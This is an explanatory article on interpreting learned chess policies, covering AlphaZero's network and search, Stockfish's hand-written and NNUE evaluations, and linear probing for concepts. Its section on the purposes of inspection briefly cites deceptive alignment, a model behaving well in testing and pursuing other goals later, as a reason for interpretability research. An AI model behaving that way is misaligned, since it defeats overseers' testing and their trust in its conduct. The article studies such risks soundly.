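# Inspecting learned policies for the concepts they use

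## What does it mean to ask which concepts a learned policy uses?

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. People can write such a rule by hand, but a learned policy gets its rule from a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the actions turn out well. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but the weights alone don't explain why the policy chooses an action. Researchers who inspect a learned policy for its concepts try to turn those numbers into a description that a person could check and use, for instance that a chess policy takes king safety into account. This work is part of the field of interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the need for that field to the fact that designers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns.

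Much of the evidence comes from chess because players have been naming its concepts for centuries and programmers have written many of those concepts as functions in chess engines. Since 2017, chess has also had networks that play above human level, with the help of a search program, without ever having seen a human game. If such a network uses concepts like king safety or passed pawns, it learned them without being taught. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

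### Inside AlphaZero

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm to train separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could handle all three. In a 100-game match, the chess copy beat Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

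AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position as an 8×8 grid with 119 numbers on every square. Each square has 14 numbers for the current position and 14 for each of the seven positions before it. In each set of 14, twelve mark which piece, if any, stands there (six types for each side) and two record repetitions. The remaining seven numbers encode the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters.

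From there the grid passes through 20 layers. A layer is one step of computation that turns a grid of numbers into another grid, and the numbers that come out of it for a given position are its activations: here 256 per square, 16,384 in all. Almost all the layers are residual blocks, which keep what they receive and add a correction to it:

x_l = ReLU( x_(l−1) + g_l(x_(l−1)) )

Here x_l is the activations after layer l, g_l is a pair of learned filters (convolutions) that combine each square with its neighbours, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Published layer counts differ by one. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) gives 20 layers, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gives 19 residual blocks. The Chessprogramming wiki describes one plain convolutional layer followed by 19 blocks, which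 fits both counts. Because each filter reaches only adjacent squares, it takes several layers to compute a fact such as "the bishop in this corner attacks the queen in that one".

After the last layer, the computation splits into two branches. The policy head produces a number for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares), and the program discards the illegal moves and turns the remaining numbers into probabilities. The value head computes AlphaZero's value function, which estimates how good a situation is. Its output is a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win) that estimates the expected result.

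DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so outside researchers who want a comparable network can use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Leela began as a re-creation of AlphaZero and switched to a transformer, a different type of network, in 2022.

### Search and self-play

The network produces its output in a single pass. In a game, AlphaZero uses the network within a search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows a possible continuation. At every step, it favours moves that have few visits so far, a high probability from the network and a high average value in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result feeds into the averages for the moves that led there. After the simulations,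 the program counts how often the search visited each move from the current position. These counts, scaled to add up to one, form a second set of move probabilities, and in match play AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits.

Training uses the search as a teacher. The weights start out random. The program plays against itself and chooses every move by a search of 800 simulations; when a game ends, the rules supply the result. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce an error, then works on this quantity:

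loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the game's result, z, and the network's forecast of it, v. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, agree with the visit counts, π. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing large. Training thus pushes the network to predict, in one pass, where 800 simulations would have gone. Silver and colleagues ran the cycle for 700,000 steps and 44 million chess games, which took nine hours on DeepMind's hardware.

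They also listed all the knowledge they had put in: the rules of chess, the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves (to set the amount of random exploration) and a cap on game length. Piece values, openings and king safety are not on the list, and the loss has no term for them. A conventional engine has code for king safety that someone wrote and tuned. If the trained network tends to protect its king, it does so because weights with that effect better predicted results and visit counts.

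"AlphaZero's policy" can mean either the network's probabilities p or the move that the network and search select together. McGrath and colleagues study the network alone, and they warn that the move it rates most probable may not be the one AlphaZero would play with search. Training brings the two closer but does not make them equal.

### What counts as a concept

The usual definition of a concept in this literature is deliberately minimal: any function that takes a position and returns a number. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint of the same study, gives the bishop pair as an unambiguous example. The function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

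Mobility is harder to define. It is meant to measure how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's, but whoever programs it has to decide which moves count and how much weight to give a rook's freedom relative to a knight's. Two competent programmers would write different functions. If a researcher looks for mobility in a network and finds only a rough match, the network may lack the concept, or it may contain a version with different weightings. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for every concept that mixes facts about the board with a judgement of their importance, such as an engine's overall score for threats.

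The thin definition makes concepts easy to test for, but it covers only what somebody can already write down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the 2023 preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues therefore define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". They represent it as a direction in the network's activations and test whether another player, human or machine, can learn it and solve problems better as a result. Such a concept may have no name or agreed formula.

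### Present, decodable, used, decisive

"The network uses this concept" can mean at least four things, some of them stronger claims than others. Much confusion in the field comes from using evidence for a weak claim to support a strong one. An example of a concept is "the opponent's queen can be captured", which is 1 if true of a chess position and 0 if not.

The weakest claim is that the concept is present, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could compute its value from the activations. In chess this claim is nearly trivial because the whole board is visible. A short program can read the input grid, generate the legal moves and check whether one of them captures the queen. Every concept defined as a function of the position is present in the input for the same reason, including those no player would care about. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory,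 the network's computation can preserve or lose information about its input but cannot create it. McGrath and colleagues compare an image with an encrypted copy, which contains the same information but is useless to a viewer.

A concept is decodable when a simple reader can recover it from the network's activations. The reader is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A linear reader applied to the raw board cannot get the queen example right in general, because whether a rook attacks the queen depends on where both pieces stand and on the squares between them being empty, and a weighted sum cannot express that combination of conditions. But if some layer computes a grid that is positive on the queen's square when a capture is possible and zero everywhere else, adding up the grid is enough. The reader's success is then evidence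 that the network has done the computation a linear reader cannot do, provided that the reader also beats readers trained on the raw input and on an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues found this concept and many others decodable from AlphaZero.

Even if the reader succeeds, the rest of the network may not use that grid. The policy uses the concept only if changing the concept's internal encoding changes what the policy does. To test this, a researcher would take a position in which the queen can be captured, alter the activations so that the reader outputs "no capture", run the remaining layers, and see whether the probability of the capturing move falls. A reader alone cannot show that the policy uses the concept, partly because it may have learned to detect a related one, such as "some valuable piece is under attack", that nearly always gives the same answer.

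Interventions also have problems, which McGrath and colleagues describe. The natural approach is to change the board, but changing one concept can change another. For example, moving a threatened queen to safety also puts the king in check if the queen was shielding it from attack. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may give them values that no real position produces, and the later layers can then return nonsense. Studies of language models have found the same gap between the information that can be decoded from a model's activations and the information the model uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that removed grammatical information from a model's activations and measured how much its performance suffered. Removing information with a high decoding score did not always have a large effect.

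Last, a used concept is decisive only if it determines which move the policy chooses. Suppose capturing the queen allows the opponent to mate on the back rank. The encoding of "queen can be captured" might raise the probability of the capture from 5 to 40 per cent, while a quiet defensive move has 50 per cent. Deleting the encoding would change the output, so the concept is used, but the top move would stay the same. In another position, where two moves are nearly level, a much smaller change in probability would change the top move. Whether a concept is decisive therefore depends on the position. It also depends on whether "policy" means the network alone or the network combined with search, because the network may favour the capture while the search finds the mate and directs its visits to other moves.

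The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A network could use a concept that it encodes non-linearly, and a linear probe would miss it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a probe's poor performance as a sign that the property is absent, which does not follow.

Other writers make similar distinctions in different terms. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the agent's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. Usefulness is an additional consideration. For example, the texture of the walls may be readable in the brain of a rat looking for food in a maze but make no difference to the search.

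Papers differ in what they mean when they say a network "represents" a concept. McGrath and colleagues assume that a network represents a concept when a linear reader can predict it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a part of the model must respond to instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating that part must change the concept's role in the prediction. Two papers can therefore both report that a network represents king safety when one has shown that the concept can be decoded and the other that the network uses it.

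### What an inspection is for

How strong a claim an auditor needs depends on the purpose, which is often to predict the policy's choices in new situations. A correct account of the concepts behind the policy's moves would help because, unlike a record of ten thousand games, it would extend to positions nobody has tried. To give such an account, the auditor has to know which concepts the policy uses and roughly when they determine the move, not just which concepts can be decoded.

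Finding faults before they appear requires a slightly different kind of inspection. A policy that overlooks a certain kind of threat may have no readable encoding of it, or may have one that fails to influence the output in some positions. The policy blunders either way, so its behaviour doesn't distinguish the two faults, which probably need different repairs. Barez and colleagues want this kind of knowledge mainly for safety. They argue that safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during testing and pursues other goals later.

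Schut and colleagues instead want people to learn the principles behind the decisions of systems that outplay every human. The inspection has succeeded if grandmasters who study examples of a concept get better at finding moves that apply it, even if nobody has shown exactly how the network computes the concept.

### Where researchers disagree

On one view, strong networks converge on concepts much like ours. Earlier networks found to have human concepts may have picked them up from their training data, which came from humans and often included human labels. AlphaZero learned without human data or labels, so McGrath and colleagues infer that if human concepts appear in AlphaZero, they will probably appear elsewhere. They say their results are far from a complete understanding of the system.

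Schut and colleagues, a group that shares several members with the first, emphasize knowledge that only machines have. They divide knowledge into what humans and machines share, what only humans have and what only machines have, and they criticize interpretability research for trying to fit everything into the shared part. Their example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. They argue that such knowledge can be extracted and taught even though it is foreign to us. The two views are compatible, because a network can represent king safety and also things for which no player has a word. But the two groups disagree about how much of the play the familiar concepts account for, and a list of successful decodings cannot settle that, since the researchers chose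 the concepts on the list.

More sceptical researchers distrust explanations made after training and prefer models designed to be readable. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that an after-the-fact explanation may not match the model's actual reasoning, and that their own probes measure correlation, not causation. They cite work on a popular technique for highlighting the important parts of an input, which produced visually indistinguishable explanations for a trained network and an untrained one. They proceed anyway because a readable model is often unavailable, since AlphaZero already exists and the strongest systems may not be the readable ones.

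## What can be read from a program with a hand-written evaluation and explicit search?

Until about 2020, the strongest conventional chess engines combined a hand-written evaluation function, which scored a position without looking ahead, with a hand-written search, which tried out continuations and applied the evaluation to the positions at the end of them. A programmer can print what either part did, so these engines are the obvious standard of comparison for attempts to read a network like AlphaZero's. However, they are less readable than their source code suggests.

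### A score made of named terms

The design goes back to Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He calculated that a machine that followed every line to the end of the game would face about 10^120 variations from the starting position. He proposed to stop much earlier and estimate how good the position was, using a formula built from players' maxims:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

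Each letter stands for White's count of a feature minus Black's. The first six letters are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights (n) and pawns; d, s and i are for doubled, backward and isolated pawns; and m is for legal moves. The king gets 200 points so that losing it outweighs everything else.

Suppose White has two rooks and a bishop against a rook and two bishops, and six pawns against seven. Two of White's pawns are isolated and none of Black's are, White has 30 legal moves to Black's 38, and everything else is level. The formula then gives:

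- rooks: 5 × (2 − 1) = +5.0
- bishops: 3 × (1 − 2) = −3.0
- pawns: 6 − 7 = −1.0
- isolated pawns: −0.5 × (2 − 0) = −1.0
- mobility: 0.1 × (30 − 38) = −0.8
- total: −0.8

White is a point ahead on material, but weak pawns and cramped pieces make the total score favor Black. We can also answer what-if questions exactly. If both isolated pawns were repaired, the score would be +0.2. We don't need a probe to find out whether this evaluation uses the concept of an isolated pawn, because the concept is a term in the formula with a weight of 0.5. Shannon called that weight a rough estimate and thought the maxims themselves had only "a kind of statistical validity".

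Later programs kept this form and added more terms. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list a complex evaluation function among the reasons their machine beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The chip in the 1996 version of Deep Blue recognised about 6,400 features of a position, and the redesigned 1997 chip over 8,000. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. The designers could say what each feature meant, but a list of 8,000 meanings is hard to use as an explanation.

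Stockfish, the open-source engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, grouped its details under thirteen headings. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, describe what went into each:

- Material adds up the pieces, with an adjustment for where they stand.
- Imbalance rewards certain combinations, above all the bishop pair.
- Winnable scales the score down in endings that are known to be hard to win.
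- Pawns, Knights, Bishops, Rooks and Queens are five separate terms for how well those pieces are placed. A knight on a central outpost earns a bonus, for example, and an isolated pawn a penalty.
- Passed estimates the chances of promoting a pawn.
- Mobility counts the safe squares that the pieces can reach.
- Space counts secure squares in the centre.
- Threats covers attacks on the opponent's weak points.
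- King safety covers attacks on the king.

Stockfish computed each term twice, once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, and blended the two results according to how much material was left. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces a real example that the developers included in a June 2021 code change. In that example, Black is a pawn up, and positive numbers favour White.

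| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Bishops | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Rooks | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Queens | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | 0.00 | −0.03 |
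| Total | −1.03 | −2.14 |

The columns add up, apart from a rounding error of 0.01 in the first. White's pieces move more freely, but Black's extra pawn and passed pawns count for more. The final score is −1.00, about a pawn in Black's favour. No blend of −1.03 and −2.14 equals −1.00, so even this table leaves out some small adjustment.

### Alpha-beta search and the principal variation

Shannon's rule for choosing a move from the scores of positions is minimax, which assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. In his example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black would choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the first.

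Alpha-beta search makes the same choice but examines fewer positions. Suppose Black's replies to the second move score −3, −7 and −2, and the program examines them in that order. After the first reply, the second move can be worth at most −3 to White. White already has a move worth +1, so the program can skip the other two replies without changing its choice. The search is named after two bounds that the program keeps as it moves through the tree. Alpha is the score that one side has already secured, and beta is the highest score that the other side can hold it to.

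If every position offers 36 moves, a search of four half-moves (two by each side) ends in about 1.7 million positions. Alpha-beta pruning evaluates only 2,591 of them if it examines the best moves first.

The search also yields the principal variation, the line of play in which both sides make the moves the search scores as best. In plain alpha-beta, the score of the current position equals the evaluation of the position at the end of that line. An inspector can therefore print the chosen move, the expected continuation, the final position and the thirteen terms for that position. Together these read like a reason for the move. For example, the engine moved its knight to f5 because the expected continuation includes a certain exchange, after which Black's king safety is 0.9 worse.

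It is harder to learn why the engine rejected a move. In the example above, the second move was worth −7, but the program stopped searching it once it had established that its value was at most −3. The record therefore shows that the move was bad enough to discard, but not how bad it was. To get the exact value, the inspector has to run a new search restricted to that move, which most engines allow.

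### Searching through exchanges

A formula that counts pieces gives badly wrong results in the middle of an exchange. In Shannon's example, a trade of queens, White has captured Black's queen and Black has not yet recaptured. If the search stops there, the evaluation is nine points too high. Shannon concluded that a program should apply the formula only to quiet positions.

Engines handle this with an extension called quiescence search. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program keeps examining captures, and sometimes other forcing moves, until the position settles. Captures are rarely compulsory, so at each step the side to move can also decline to capture and accept the current evaluation. In the queen example, the search plays the recapture, and the score drops from +9 to 0. An inspector can print these extra moves too, and needs them because the score comes from the evaluation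 terms of the position after the recapture.

Because of quiescence search, a concept can also affect the program's play without appearing in its list of evaluation terms. Shannon considered adding terms for exchanges in progress and decided that the program would handle them better by examining specific variations. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation similarly needed a look-ahead search to account for various forks, promotions and attacks that the engine's later neural network detects from the position alone. The old Stockfish had no term for forks among its thirteen, but it regularly found them by searching ahead to positions where a piece had been captured.

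### How far the printout explains the play

The printed terms have definitions, but each weight has its present value only because versions of Stockfish with that value won more games. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the Stockfish project's wiki, explains that experts wrote the concepts by hand and that the project then tested and tuned them with Fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play large numbers of games between versions of the engine. Training also fitted AlphaZero's weights to results, but unlike AlphaZero's, each of Stockfish's weights multiplies a quantity that somebody defined.

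A term's name also doesn't always describe exactly what it measures. Stockfish's Material term includes a bonus for location, so moving a knight to a better square can raise Material as well as Knights. King safety, one of the more intricate terms, depends on weak squares, the pawns around the king and the opponent's attacking pieces. Yet Pálsson and Björnsson found that in positions where the hand-written evaluation and the network favoured opposite sides, the hand-written evaluation often overrated an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen. The printout correctly shows what the formula computed, but the formula can still be a poor measure of danger.

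The printout alone doesn't show whether a term was decisive, because deleting a term changes the score of every position in the tree, for both players, and the search may then settle on different lines. Suppose the best line after a knight move ends in a position worth +0.60, and the best line after a rook move ends in one worth +0.45. King safety favours the first position by 0.30, and the other terms together favour the second by 0.15. Subtracting king safety from these two scores would put the rook move ahead, but a search without the term might not lead to these two positions. The only reliable test is to delete the term and run the whole search again. This is possible with a hand-written evaluation, where the deletion removes king safety and nothing else.

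The search tree is also too large for anyone to read in full, though anyone can check a single end position. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on average. Stockfish's announcement of version 18 gives over 500 million a second on the most powerful hardware, or over five billion in ten seconds. The principal variation is only the single line of play that the search rates best for both sides, and the case for the chosen move also includes an answer to everything else either side could have tried. If every position had 36 moves, even the smallest tree that proves the score at a depth of ten half-moves would have about 121 million end positions.

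Real engines search far deeper than ten half-moves by examining moves that look unpromising less thoroughly, so rules of thumb in the search code partly explain their choices. Stockfish 18 also adjusts its evaluations during the search, based on patterns found in the search itself, so a position's score depends partly on what the program searched earlier.

### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

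The network that replaced the thirteen terms is called NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Yu Nasu published the design in 2018 for shogi. It is far smaller than AlphaZero's network because it has to run inside an alpha-beta search that visits millions of positions a second.

Its speed comes from the input. Stockfish's first version described the board from each side's point of view by combinations of three facts: where that side's king stands, what another piece is and where it stands. With 64 king squares, 10 kinds of piece and 64 piece squares, there are 40,960 possible combinations, of which at most 30 apply at once. Each combination has its own list of 256 learned numbers, and the first layer simply adds up the lists that apply. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program does not start again:

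new sum = old sum − list(king e1, knight g1) + list(king e1, knight f3)

A side's sum has to be fully recalculated only when that side's king moves. A few small layers then turn the sums for both sides into one score. Later versions, including the one that Pálsson and Björnsson studied, have eight sets of these layers and use one depending on the number of pieces on the board. They also feed simple values for pieces on squares directly to the output.

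NNUE was added to Stockfish's code on 6 August 2020, when Stockfish's blog announced that both evaluations were available. The first release to include it, version 12, was released on 2 September, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Pálsson and Björnsson put the immediate gain at 80 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player rated 80 Elo higher than an opponent is expected to score about 61 per cent of the points in a match.

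For a while, developers could print both evaluations of the same position. In the example from June 2021, the hand-written evaluation is −1.00, in Black's favour, and the network's is +1.54, in White's favour. The printout breaks the hand-written evaluation into thirteen lines, but it splits the network's into only two numbers, one for material, which favours Black by 0.57, and one labelled "positional", which favours White by 2.12. The positional number covers everything that the hand-written evaluation divides among mobility, king safety, threats and other terms.

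The June 2021 change also added a way to probe the network from outside, by removing a piece from the board, evaluating the position again and recording the difference. By this measure White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's queen only 5.04, which at least shows how much the network's values depend on the position. Strangely, Black's pawn on h4 appears to help White by 1.17. But removing that pawn leaves White's king on h1 in check from Black's rook on h5 with Black to move, which the rules of chess do not allow. The figure may reflect the network's response to an impossible position more than the pawn's value.

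Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written evaluation in frozen form for five releases, then deleted it. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their reasons. They had hoped the old code might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it did not. It made up roughly a quarter of the program and was no longer important for its strength. The forum post quoted earlier puts the network about 250 Elo ahead, enough to take some 81 per cent of the points. The post also dates the removal to August 2023, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up on 13 July, after the removal. Version 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without the old evaluation. Stockfish's announcement describes a transition to "a fully neural network-based approach".

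The concept of threats has since returned as an input to the network. Version 18 includes "Threat Inputs", which indicate directly which pieces are under threat. An inspector therefore knows that information about threats is available to the network from the start. The learned weights determine how much that information counts in a given position, and no printed term records it.

### Four designs compared

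Replacing the evaluation left Stockfish's search in place. Other designs give up more of the printable record.

| Design | What an inspector can print | What has no readable form |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation (Deep Blue, Stockfish 11) | The principal variation, the reply that refutes any other move, and named terms for any position | The reason for the value of each tuned weight |
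| Alpha-beta search with a learned evaluation (Stockfish since 16.1) | The same lines, with an overall score for each position | The grounds for each score |
| Tree search guided by a network (AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero) | Visit counts, average values and the network's probability for each move in the tree | The grounds for each score, and the preferences that steer the search |
| Network without search | A value or probability for each legal move | Everything between the board and those numbers |

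With a learned evaluation, alpha-beta search still shows the expected line and the final position that produced the score. This is enough to answer many practical questions. If the line ends with Black a rook down, the reason for the move is clear without a breakdown of the score into evaluation terms. The lack of a breakdown matters in quiet positions, where material is level and the network rates one side half a pawn better.

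AlphaZero's search tree is much smaller than Stockfish's, but it is harder to interpret. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the version of Stockfish it played. A move's value in AlphaZero is an average over many simulations, so it can't be traced to a single final position. An inspector can list the most visited line, the closest equivalent to a principal variation, but the evaluation at the end of that line may not match the move's value. The network's output also determines much of what the search examines. If the network gives a move a very low probability, the search may hardly visit it, and the record then contains no refutation of the move.

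A network can also play chess without explicit search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how Stockfish 16 would rate each legal move, using about 15 billion ratings from 10 million games. To play, the program runs the network for every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted value. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players. Stockfish had searched to produce the ratings before training, but the network received only the results. The program therefore has no search tree to inspect for any given move. Finding out whether the network does something like look-ahead internally would require experiments on its activations.

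Some later work again produces a readable record of the search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2025) trained language models on chess and other board games. In one version, a conventional search program uses the model to evaluate positions, which leaves a search tree like AlphaZero's. In the other, the model writes out a search tree as text before it gives its move. Anyone can read that text, but it explains the move only if the move depends on it. A researcher could test this by altering a branch of the written tree and checking whether the model still chooses the same move.

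## Can human concepts be decoded from a network that was never taught them?

AlphaZero has no hand-written term for king safety that an inspector could print, but its activations may still contain the same information in a form that a simple model can recover. McGrath and colleagues tested this by trying to predict chess concepts from the network's activations. They used the terms of Stockfish's old evaluation and more than a hundred other concepts that they programmed themselves. To predict each concept, they used a linear probe, a small model that computes a weighted sum of activations.

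### How a linear probe works

Take the concept "the side to move can capture the opponent's queen". To probe for it, a researcher does the following:

1. Write a function c that computes the concept for any position: 1 if such a capture is possible, 0 if not.
2. Run the function on a large collection of positions to label them.
3. Feed the same positions to the network and record the activations, z, at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
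4. Find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that bring w·z + b as close as possible to the labels.
5. Score the result on positions that played no part in step 4.

For concepts with a numerical value, such as Stockfish's score for mobility, step 4 means minimising this quantity over N positions:

(1/N) Σ (w·z_n + b − c_n)² + λ (Σ |w_i| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error. The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Each layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, so without the penalty the probe could fit accidental quirks of its training positions. Because the penalty is on the weights' absolute values, it also tends to push most of them to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse, meaning that it uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe passes the weighted sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1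 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The score for numerical concepts is the coefficient of determination, r²:

r² = 1 − Σ (c_m − ĉ_m)² / Σ (c_m − c̄)²

Here ĉ_m is the probe's prediction for test position m, and c̄ is the average value of the concept. Suppose the concept has values of −2, 0, 1 and 5 in four test positions, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 2 and 4. The squared errors total 3. Always guessing the average, 1, would give squared errors totalling 26, so r² is 1 − 3/26, or about 0.88. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of yes and no positions and rescaled the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time then scores 0.8.

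### Probing AlphaZero for 209 concepts

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human play, removed duplicate positions, and sampled 100,000 positions to fit the probes, 30,000 to choose λ and another 30,000 to score the results. Some yes-or-no concepts are rare, so balancing them left fewer training positions, but never fewer than 50,363.

Stockfish 8 supplied twelve evaluation terms and the total score. These make 93 concepts when counted separately for each side, for the difference between the sides and for the phases of the game. The other 116 concepts are more specific and include forks, pins, open files, many details of pawn structure and mate threats. A mate threat is present when the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn.

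The team fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer of many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals over a million training steps. The scores for one concept form a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. Because every checkpoint was given the same positions from human games, any change in score between checkpoints had to come from a change in the network. The grids looked much the same for a second AlphaZero trained from a different random start.

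Probes could hardly decode Stockfish's total score for the first 16,000 steps. They then improved quickly. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues call this accuracy surprising, which is fair for a network that has never seen Stockfish's formula. But an r² of 0.75 still leaves a typical error half as large as the spread of the scores, so such a probe separates winning from losing positions more reliably than it ranks two roughly level ones.

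Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 training steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing fastest. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after about the tenth. The researchers infer that the later layers are choosing a move or computing something that was not on the list of concepts tested.

The rise in decodability across layers makes sense for a concept like queen capture, since AlphaZero's filters need several layers to connect the queen with a bishop that attacks it from the far corner. The mate threat became easier to decode throughout the network. It depends on what the opponent could do next, and McGrath and colleagues take its decodability as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen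 Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair shows up most clearly near the end of training, in the middle and late layers.

Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance, by contrast, were easiest to decode at an early layer of well-trained networks and became harder to decode in later layers. The network may use them as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may keep them in a non-linear form that the probe can't read. The probe scores fit both explanations. As AlphaZero got stronger during training, the match with Stockfish's threats score first improved and then got worse, possibly because the stronger network evaluates threats in its own way. An inspector who looked only at the last layer would have missed all three concepts.

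Some concepts never became decodable. Probes for the number of pawns on the same colour as their own side's only bishop scored poorly even at their best, and scores for a few concepts stayed near zero at every layer and checkpoint. Most of the failures involved pawns. The penalty on the probes' weights may partly explain this, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board and a probe needs more weights to track them.

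### What the probe's errors had in common

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They looked at the worst 0.05 per cent, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take back. Stockfish's evaluation puts White about nine points down, and the engine relies on quiescence search to play out the recapture. AlphaZero's search has no equivalent, so a simulation can stop halfway through an exchange and leave the network to judge the position as it stands. The network is trained to predict the result of the game, and an even trade of queens won't by itself lose the game for White, so training pushes the network to account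 for the recapture. If its activations reflect a level position, a probe reading them will predict a score near zero and have a large error against the label of −9, even though its prediction is accurate about the game.

The preprint presents this difference in search as the reason for the outliers, but the published version calls it a hypothesis. Some evidence supports it. On a map that places positions with similar activations close together, the outliers formed clusters, so the network seems to treat them as alike. The team also reports that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint it tried, and that it did not tune the cut-off. Still, the evidence comes from a dozen positions for one concept. Relabelling the positions with Stockfish's score after quiescence search would directly test whether the large errors disappear.

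### Does the credit belong to the network or to the probe?

A probe is a trained model, so if it is flexible enough, it can learn to compute a concept from any complete description of the board. Its success is then no evidence of what the network has computed. Keeping the probe linear reduces this problem but does not remove it, so McGrath and colleagues compared their probes' scores with several baselines.

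One baseline applies the same probe to the raw input, and another applies it to the network before training. The second baseline is needed because each layer of the untrained network turns the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and even random mixing on that scale can make some concepts easier to read with a weighted sum. For most of the concepts in the study, the probe scored low on both baselines and much higher on the trained network, which is good evidence that training produced the difference.

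The raw-input baseline needs careful interpretation because of the sparsity penalty. McGrath and colleagues tested a beginner's count of material, which assigns 1 point to a pawn, 3 to a knight or bishop, 5 to a rook and 9 to a queen. They could predict each side's total from any layer, including the input, but they could predict the difference between the totals only after training. These results seem contradictory, because if both totals are weighted sums of the input, their difference is too.

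Some arithmetic suggests what happened. To compute one side's total from the input, the probe needs a weight of 1 on each of 48 pawn squares, 3 on each of 64 knight squares, and so on, which adds up to 1,328. For the difference it needs twice that, 2,656. At λ = 0.003, the lowest rate in the study, the penalty comes to about 8. If the two sides typically differ by two points, guessing the average every time costs a squared error of only about 4, so the fitting procedure does better to give up on the exact formula. One side's total varies far more, from 39 points at the start to a handful in an endgame, and there the exact formula is worth its price. (This assumes that nobody rescaled the material counts before fitting.)

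So a low score on the raw input can mean that a weighted sum cannot express the concept, as with queen capture, or only that the sum would need too many weights, as with material. If the score then rises with depth, the network's computation has produced the rise in both cases, but for material it may only have gathered a simple sum into a few activations. McGrath and colleagues conclude much the same about material. The same is probably true of Stockfish's total score, since material makes up a large part of it.

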